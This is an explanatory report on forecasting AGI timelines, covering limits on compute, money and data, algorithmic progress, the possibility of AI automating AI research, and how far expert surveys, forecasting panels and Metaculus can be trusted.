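AI companies have increased the compute used to train notable models four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to the research group Epoch AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and another from Epoch, that the world's AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest training runs would use about 410 times as much compute at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, while world capacity would be about 120 times as large. The largest runs' share of that capacity would have to grow to about three and a half times its 2026 level.

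Companies have some room to make final training runs larger by moving chips from experiments, because these runs use only a small part of their chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. But running fewer experiments may lead to fewer improvements, and companies also need chips to serve their customers.

Money is a firmer limit. AI companies are already investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If the $300 billion that large technology companies planned to spend in 2025 tripled every year, it would pass $70 trillion in 2030, more than twice the annual output of the United States. At 50% growth a year, it would reach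 about $2.3 trillion. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for most of their spending. The trend can therefore continue only if chips become much cheaper or revenue takes over from investors as the main source of funding within a few years.

Electricity and local politics could slow construction before the money runs out. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. That is still small compared with what companies spend in a single year. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a comment on an online forum, estimates that training compute will keep growing until some time between 2029 and 2031, with systems that draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as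 five large nuclear reactors produce, and cost at least $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence because it is one commenter's estimate.

The comment also describes a memory limit. To run a large model efficiently, a company has to spread it across the memory of many linked chips. Companies have enough compute to train models with tens of trillions of parameters, but most of the hardware installed by 2026 can't run them efficiently. Google's newest chips can, but the commenter expects Nvidia's equivalent to be plentiful only in late 2028 or 2029. Until then, some companies could train models that they could not afford to offer to customers.

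### Data and better algorithms

Chan and colleagues report that, on present trends, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. For the trend to hold, models will have to learn mainly from data they generate. They already do this in mathematics and coding, where a model makes many attempts and a computer checks which ones work. The method also suits AI research, because an agent can change a program and measure the result. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

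Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list yearly gains of 3-fold for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from existing data, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. Another study found yearly gains of only 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

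The difference matters a great deal for 2030. Epoch combines many test results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Cunningham and colleagues find that each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points. If a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, as they assume, the index should rise each year by roughly these amounts:

| Growth in training compute | Algorithms 3 times as efficient each year | Algorithms 10 times as efficient each year |
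|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 17 points | 25 points |
| Twofold a year | 12 points | 19 points |
| None | 7 points | 15 points |

Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than a year earlier. Slow algorithmic progress with fast growth in compute would produce close to that pace, and so would fast algorithmic progress with almost no growth in compute. A chip shortage would cut the pace by more than half in the first case but hardly affect it in the second. Developers have published so little about their training compute since 2024 that outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

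The second case also assumes that better algorithms keep helping when compute stops growing. The finding that algorithms improved faster for large models than for small ones gives reason to doubt this, since some methods may help only at a scale that developers have not yet reached. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found algorithms for large models because their employers kept building larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found other algorithms.

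### Ord's case for slowing after 2027

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks the boost to AI progress from extra compute is weakening. Developers can use compute for pre-training, for reinforcement learning, or for inference, which means running the finished model and letting it reason for longer. Pre-training compute had stopped growing when he made the argument. GPT-5 used less of it than the model before it, according to Epoch estimates reported by the news site Transformer.

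Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to use more compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half as large, so reinforcement learning would need two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute, to match the gain from a single 100-fold increase in inference.

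This was feasible at first because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord estimated in February 2026 that they could expand it about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. By his ratio, those two steps together would help no more than a tenfold increase in inference. After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money each time somebody uses the model. He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

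Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but disputes both the 10,000-fold figure and how long the cost burden lasts. Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on OpenAI charts that had no numbers on the compute axis. Better training methods can also make reinforcement learning more efficient. The cost of inference at any given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later.

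Epoch's reply is more convincing about the use of AI than about the arrival of new abilities. Falling prices help everyone who wants last year's ability, but the first system that can do something new still costs the full price. Ord describes scaling as weakening rather than stopping, and thought it might become "half as big a deal". In the top left cell of the table, halving the contribution of compute would lower the yearly gain from 17 points to about 12, and a milestone four years away would take about five and a half. His forecast mainly concerns 2027 and later, so the results of 2026 can't refute it.

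### Whether present methods are enough

Some researchers think that no amount of extra compute and data would bring current methods to AGI. LeCun, for example, thinks language models lack a model of the world, the ability to predict the results of an action. This ability lets a person or an animal compare possible actions before choosing one. He thinks more text and larger models don't supply it, so developers need a different kind of system.

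Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "hitting a wall". He argues that systems that learn statistical patterns remain unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and that developers should combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI sooner than Marcus does, but he too has said that current systems lack abilities that may require breakthroughs, including learning continually after training, planning over long periods and performing consistently across tasks.

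Results from 2026 contradicted several claims that sceptics had made a year or two earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar video games in fewer moves than most people, and AI systems produced new mathematics. In 2025 it was reasonable to expect language models to fail at either task. The general prediction that progress would soon stall has also been wrong so far.

Marcus's claim about methods is harder to judge. The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis paired a language model with Lean, which checks proofs mechanically. This resembles the combination of learned patterns and explicit rules that Marcus recommends, so he can call it a step away from current methods even if a developer calls it a success of those methods.

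Hassabis's list has held up better. In METR's newer tests, models still did worse on work that calls for judgement. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. A model that starts each project without remembering the last one may also depend on longer and longer records of its own work, which partly substitute for learning.

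If AGI requires a breakthrough, its arrival date depends on when someone finds it, and trends in compute don't show when that will happen. This widens the range of plausible dates in both directions. Few people expected much from the first GPT model when it appeared in 2018, and seven years later language models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody knows whether the next method is already in an obscure paper or decades away. Inputs such as compute do affect how many ideas researchers can test, and AI could increase that number considerably.

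### AI that does AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Observers disagree about the early signs of this, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Some think this feedback loop has started, while others compare AI to earlier tools, such as spreadsheets, that made people faster but left them in charge.

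The argument is that better AI adds to the research workforce, which then produces better AI and so enlarges the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models.

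Adding researchers may not speed up progress, because easy ideas run out. Chan and colleagues name three other obstacles. Experiments need compute and training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of the number of researchers.

Whether progress feeds on itself depends on two quantities. The first, r, is the return to research, or the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The second, s, is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithms improve by 1%, because better algorithms make AI more capable and the AI does more of the research. With no growth in chips or human staff, progress keeps accelerating if

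r × s > 1

If the product of r and s is 0.5, a 10% improvement leads to another of about 5%, then 2.5%, and the extra gains fade out. If it is 1.2, a 10% improvement leads to another of 12%, then about 14%, and the gains keep growing. Both r and s can change, so this feedback loop could stop after it has started.

Once AI does all the research, s is about 1, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The pace of progress then depends on r. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed at their average, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. The first would take four and a half months, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

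The evidence for r is much weaker than this calculation suggests. In two of the three fields, the range of plausible values extends down to 0.73 and 0.38, and the loop would fade if r were below 1. The estimates are based on counting the names on published papers, which is a crude measure of research effort. The data also come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but note that r could also be higher, for example because most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training.

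*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a limit that forecasters often leave out, the time each trip around the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If a new generation takes at least three months, there can be no more than twelve in three years, and ability stays finite however much each generation improves on the last. A curve that reaches infinity by a certain date, such as the faster-than-exponential curve that gave the AI Futures Project a date in 2029, requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Ord doesn't expect any real process to follow such a curve to the end, but the formula could fit well for a while before growth meets some limit. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity.

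### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the condition is already met. They took r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. Given the slope of the capabilities index, each additional point of ability must then raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet the condition. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach 15% a point, staff would have had to become about twelve times as productive.

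The comparison depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. These are the results with the other estimates from their paper, if research effort still triples each year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Gain in research productivity needed for each point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

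With the highest estimate of r, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough to cross the threshold, but we have probably not crossed it. Faster growth in research effort lowers r, and effort has lately grown much faster than threefold, given OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point, too little in every row. Still, comparing 9% with 15% makes it seem much more certain than it is that we are below the threshold. The 9% is also an average, and later models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

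Anthropic has published the most detailed figures about its own research. The share of research work that Claude "leads" (completes with only high-level human supervision) rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May. These figures measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the staff moved to the other 74%, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, unless AI helped with the rest too. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace at that time. METR estimated in November that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by 1.3 to 3 times, and the lower end of that range is compatible with both the 1.35 limit and Anthropic's finding.

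Naam's finding that reliable success on OpenAI's own research tasks has improved slowly supports the same conclusion. If a researcher must check and repair most of what an agent produces, the agent adds much less effort than one would expect from the number of tasks it attempts. Naam's evidence covers one company over a few months, but it is more directly relevant to s than any benchmark.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, and that newer systems are probably getting close. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Chan's paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI research. It says that some tentative extrapolations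 suggest AI will do research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. Clark (2026) had gone further in May, in *Automating AI Research*, giving a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

Even if AI speeds up AI research, AGI may not follow soon. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving an algorithm whose speed a computer can measure, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could make its own training far more efficient while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Even the narrow gains might come in a short burst. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. But a system that searches for better algorithms might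 also find one that lets models keep learning on the job, which is one of the breakthroughs on Hassabis's list. Forecasts of AGI soon after automated AI research assume this kind of spillover, for which there is no direct evidence yet.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AGI can change when it arrives, which social scientists call reflexivity. AI companies pay for their chips mainly with money from investors who expect large future profits. If a respected forecast moves from 2040 to 2030, investors may provide more money and companies may buy more compute, making the earlier date more likely. If investors come to expect AGI in 2050, they may cut funding, and progress may slow as a result.

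Alarm, by contrast, can slow progress. If a forecast that AI will improve itself in 2027 persuades governments to restrict AI, it may not reach that point in 2027, and critics will say the forecasters exaggerated. Companies can also slow down on their own, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limiting how much AI's abilities may grow within a given period. Such a limit would largely determine when AI reaches a given level of ability. Going from tasks that take a working month to tasks that take a working year requires 3.6 doublings in task length, or about 14 months at the recent rate. If a law allowed only one doubling a year, it would take more than three and a half years.

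Forecasters should therefore state which policy their dates assume. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance if development continues at full speed and a 20% chance if the leading countries agree to slow down, and thinks there is a 30% chance of such an agreement. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. An official deciding whether to support the agreement needs the 60% and the 20%. The 48% is of little use for that decision because it already includes a guess about what officials will do. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasters say how their timelines change under different investment, strategic and diplomatic choices.

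Conditional forecasts are also fairer to score. If the countries do agree to slow down, nobody can check the 60% forecast, and scorers should set it aside rather than count it as a failure. But this leaves fewer forecasts to score, in a field that already has few. Conditions also give forecasters an excuse, since one whose date has passed can nearly always blame some law, pause or fall in investment. To prevent this, forecasters would have to write down in advance what counts as a slowdown, such as training compute growing less than twofold a year.

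## What surveys of experts and forecasting platforms are worth

Measured trends don't settle questions such as what level of ability counts as AGI or whether growth will slow before AI reaches it. One approach is to ask many informed people and combine their answers. The resulting forecasts differ by decades, partly because different groups answered different questions in different years.

### The AI Impacts surveys

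Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, which it sends to people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, which was carried out in December 2024 but published only in September 2026.

Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. Some estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, and others estimate when every occupation could be fully automated. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. The dates below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) for the 2016 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) for the 2023 round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) for the newest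 round.

| Survey year | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' first account of its 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the group's later paper implies 2060 for the same survey.

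Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 37, which moved the expected date only two years earlier. In a separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" by 2060. The expected date for HLMI then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers were probably reacting to ChatGPT, which came out between the two. If so, their forecasts partly reflect the AI of the survey year. The newest answers predate every model for which METR measured a time horizon of an hour or more.

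The forecast date for full automation moved much less steadily. Between 2016 and 2022 it became almost thirty years later, while the HLMI date became slightly earlier.

### Two questions that should have the same answer

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) can do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, but survey respondents in 2023 forecast it 69 years later.

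AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to the question about "every occupation" or the one about "every task", so the two groups should hold similar beliefs. Differences in wording and context must therefore explain most of the gap between their answers. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, though its definitions and the way it asks the questions may contribute. One plausible explanation is that "every occupation" makes respondents think of a surgeon or a judge and the obstacles to replacing them, while "every task" stays abstract. Another is that respondents are guessing about something so remote that small cues change their answers a lot.

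Smaller changes to a question also affect the answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions of the same question. In the fixed-years version, respondents give the probability that HLMI will exist after a stated number of years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they give the number of years until that probability reaches a stated level, such as 50%. Someone with a settled belief would give consistent answers to both, but Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years under a single definition.

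Framing mattered less for early dates. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of 10 years, while the median dates were 69 years apart. The survey is therefore more useful to an official who wants to know whether AGI could plausibly arrive within ten or fifteen years than to one who wants to know the most likely date.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a single median year. It suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is much better than one date, although it merges contradictory answers to two questions. Its shorter version, that full automation is "most likely" between those years, is less useful because it leaves out the 20% chance that automation comes before 2048.

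### Who answers, and who does not

In 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580.

A low response rate allows a lot of bias, though it doesn't prove that the answers are biased. Suppose 10% of the invited researchers responded, and half of them expect HLMI by 2045. The share of all invited researchers who expect it by then could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on what the other 90% think. One reader raised this concern in a comment beneath Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), writing that many researchers care little about AI's risks and may never have opened the survey.

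AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several pieces of evidence against the objection that its survey disproportionately drew researchers worried about AI. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else.

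These checks make it unlikely that the result about risk arose because worried researchers were more likely to respond, but they do not test for bias in the predicted dates. Those dates seem to be biased slightly late, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others did.

A larger problem is that, as Portfolio reports, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to choose whom to invite. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies, so including more company staff would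 probably make the survey's forecast dates earlier.

Surveying a different mix of experts would not necessarily produce better forecasts. Company staff see unreleased models, but many also own shares in their employer. Salvaggio adds that people who work on AGI are likely to believe in it already, since few students train for a job they think is impossible. University researchers have no such stake, but they see the newest systems later and may have built their careers on other methods. A survey that combined the two groups would still have these problems.

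Self-selection can be far stronger when people choose to attend an event. Before a public discussion of AI's dangers at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The wording and date also differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap. Polls of conference audiences and newsletter readers have the same problem, usually without a comparison group.

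### What the AAAI survey asked

People who think AGI is far away often cite a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey accompanied a report on 17 topics, for which AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, brought together 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents were in universities and 53% were in North America.

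The question covers one method, gives no date, and leaves out other routes to AGI. A researcher who thinks AI lacks one important idea and will get it in 2028 would answer "unlikely", as would one who thinks AGI is impossible. Someone who answers "likely" might expect scaling to take forty years. Salvaggio cites the figure as a reason to doubt that AGI is imminent, but it supports that conclusion only if we also assume that any new method will take a long time to find.

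A later poll shows that many researchers don't make that assumption. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| AGI will arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| AGI will arrive in three to five years | 19.4% |
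| AGI cannot be built | 3.9% |
| AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Two thirds thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and just over half thought it required a breakthrough. Those shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the sample held both opinions. The poll is too small, and its recruitment is too poorly documented, to establish what researchers in general believe, but it shows that the AAAI figure can't be converted into a date.

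The AAAI survey is useful evidence in the dispute about methods. In early 2025, most of its largely academic respondents doubted that scaling current methods would be enough to reach AGI. More than 60% also thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, which is roughly Marcus's position. The models of 2026 have given the respondents good reason to reconsider, but nobody has asked the same people again. Despite their doubts about scaling, 82% thought that the public should control any AGI that private companies develop.

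### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to track opinions more closely than an occasional survey can. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AI will outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

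Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the year by which AGI is as likely as not must be later than 2050. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians from two questions. Quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the panel's confidence.

The panel's date is later than the 2042 in the newest AI Impacts survey. This is odd because the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes physical work, which the panel's definition mostly leaves out, and the panellists had seen sixteen more months of progress. The panel includes economists and sets its threshold at a very good professional instead of an ordinary worker. Both could make its date later, but they may not be enough to explain the gap.

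For events that nobody can measure exactly, the Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters to predict what its panel will conclude. Readers can mistake these predictions for probabilities of the events themselves. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute changed this text to match the question after a critic objected. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

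A panellist who is certain that progress will fall halfway between "moderate" and "rapid" might predict that half the panel will choose "rapid", even though she doesn't think there is a 50% chance of the world being in that scenario. The AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but there panellists estimate the probability that most of the panel will agree AGI exists, so an answer of 80% means an 80% chance of that majority agreement.

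### Metaculus

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so the combined forecast can shift within hours of a new model's release. Users choose which questions to answer, and the site scores them once a question resolves. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on the site had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even on questions that include robotics, which implies arrival around 2030.

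The median later moved the other way. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for its "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for the easier "weakly general AI", with about 1,800. In little more than a year, the date for the harder question had moved about two years further into the future, while AI systems improved quickly.

This may be because people's expectations were too high in early 2025, or because robotics lagged behind software. A median also drifts later when time passes without the event, as Ann's and Ben's did. Forecasts can move in either direction, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates both earlier and later within a single year. The July figure predates both GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic.

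Neither Metaculus question uses the same definition as HLMI or the panel's AGI, so averaging the dates 2032, 2042 and 2050 would be meaningless.

### Predictions that have come due

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions about human-level AI going back to 1950 and in 2012 published an analysis of the 95 that gave a date. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whichever decade that was. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

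The philosopher Émile Torres cited a 2012 study, which found that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, to argue that AI surveys have a poor record, according to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. But the study covered only 95 predictions over six decades, which is very few, especially after dividing them into experts and others. The predictions came from people who chose to publish a date and who meant different things by AI. The two groups may also both be right.

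The AI Impacts surveys have not followed the old pattern so far, because the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. But 18 years is well within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular. If the next few surveys also give about 18 years, that would suggest the old pattern has returned.

Short-term questions are a better test, and forecasters have often underestimated AI on them. In 2022 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027. In 2023 they expected it around 2025, and models could clearly do it by 2024 at the latest. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of test scores one year ahead. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but the actual best score was about 50%. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but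 overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attacks.

Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved that result in July 2025.

The spring 2026 panel has already been similarly wrong in its forecast of METR's 80% time horizon. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

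| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results. Naam puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours, above all three groups' forecasts for December. By the autumn, OpenAI's best model had probably passed eight hours. Naam reports a 16-minute horizon for it on OpenAI's own research tasks and a 33-fold gap between those tasks and METR's, which implies about 8.8 hours on METR's suite. These figures are rounded and METR had since changed its tasks, so the true horizon could be below eight hours. Even so, the experts expected a horizon of this length about four years after the survey, and it probably came after about seven months.

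The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which was the long-run rate up to 2025 but is much slower than the recent rate. Growth from 3.4 hours to eight only in 2030 implies a doubling every two and a half to three years. The experts must have expected growth to slow sharply as soon as 2027, or they gave a cautious number for a distant year without working out what it implied. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown.

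### Whether to correct the long-range forecasts

It is reasonable to correct for a mistake that forecasters keep making. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance, but already knows she will say 50% next year, should say 50% now. Her probability should change only when something surprises her, and surprises should raise it about as often as they lower it. The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round since 2016. A reader who confidently expects it to move earlier again in the next round should already think today's date is too late.

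The argument is weaker for a survey than for one person, since each round has different respondents. The underestimates are also not independent, so ten of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Forecasts about Python, MATH and time horizons all missed mostly because developers scaled up language models faster and with better results than people expected.

The wrong forecasts also concern tasks whose results a computer can check, on which AI has improved fastest. HLMI requires AI to do every task, including those that the newest models still do badly. A forecaster can greatly underestimate progress in mathematics and still be right about progress in plumbing, or even overestimate it. Earlier generations were too optimistic about when machines would be able to do every task. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able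 to do any work a man can do.

Correcting every expert forecast by the same factor would give absurdly precise results. The experts' median forecast of the wait for an eight-hour horizon was about seven times too long. Dividing their 24-year forecast for AGI by seven would give late 2029. That date may turn out to be right, but one question about software doesn't justify it.

Officials should correct a forecast in proportion to how closely it resembles those that failed. They should adjust forecasts about time horizons or test scores heavily, and can often use the measured trend instead. For AGI itself, the record justifies a larger chance of early arrival but provides little evidence about how late it could arrive. Suppose a panel gives AGI a 15% chance by 2032, and an official thinks there is an even chance that the panel's mistake about speed extends to AGI. If the official would estimate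 45% with the mistake and keep the panel's 15% without it, the combined estimate is 30%. The official still has no reason to rule out 2070. These numbers are invented, but the method requires the official to state how far the mistake extends, which other people can then dispute.

### What a regulator can take from the answers

The spread of the answers deserves the most weight. Informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and their own answers shift by decades when the question is reworded. A regulatory plan that works only if AGI arrives before 2030, or only if it arrives after 2050, therefore contradicts a large part of expert opinion. A median year deserves very little weight, and even less without the definition of AGI, the conditions attached to the question and the month in which people answered. The survey published in September 2026 used answers that were already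 21 months old.

The shift towards earlier dates deserves some weight, mainly as evidence that progress has repeatedly surprised researchers who follow the field. Sarma and colleagues consider it strong evidence because it appears across surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models. But these methods are less independent than that suggests, because the forecasters all see the same new AI systems and read each other's forecasts. The direction can also change, as it did when forecasts on Metaculus moved to later dates.

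Opinion data can't determine policy either. Portfolio reports that in the newest AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, but 34% of researchers were most optimistic about faster global progress, 34% about slower progress and 29% about the current pace.

The reasons people give can be more valuable than their numbers, because others can check them. Delphi studies are designed to bring out those reasons by having experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's arguments and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one with 272 experts and three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study had no question about when AGI will arrive, and agreement after three rounds may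 come partly from a wish to agree. But an official who knows why an expert gave a number can see which new evidence should change it.

The interviews by Field and colleagues are useful because they identify a risk that regulators can monitor. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although they disagreed about timelines. Respondents to a 2016 survey had thought explosive progress after high-level machine intelligence was possible but improbable. Regulators can't verify a researcher's forecast that such systems will arrive in 2035, but they can require companies to report how much of their research AI does and whether that makes the research faster.

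## Whether regulators should act before the evidence is firm

Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from near 0% to near 100%, and their predicted dates for AGI differ by decades. Regulators who wait for better evidence are still making a decision, because companies keep building and releasing systems while officials study them.

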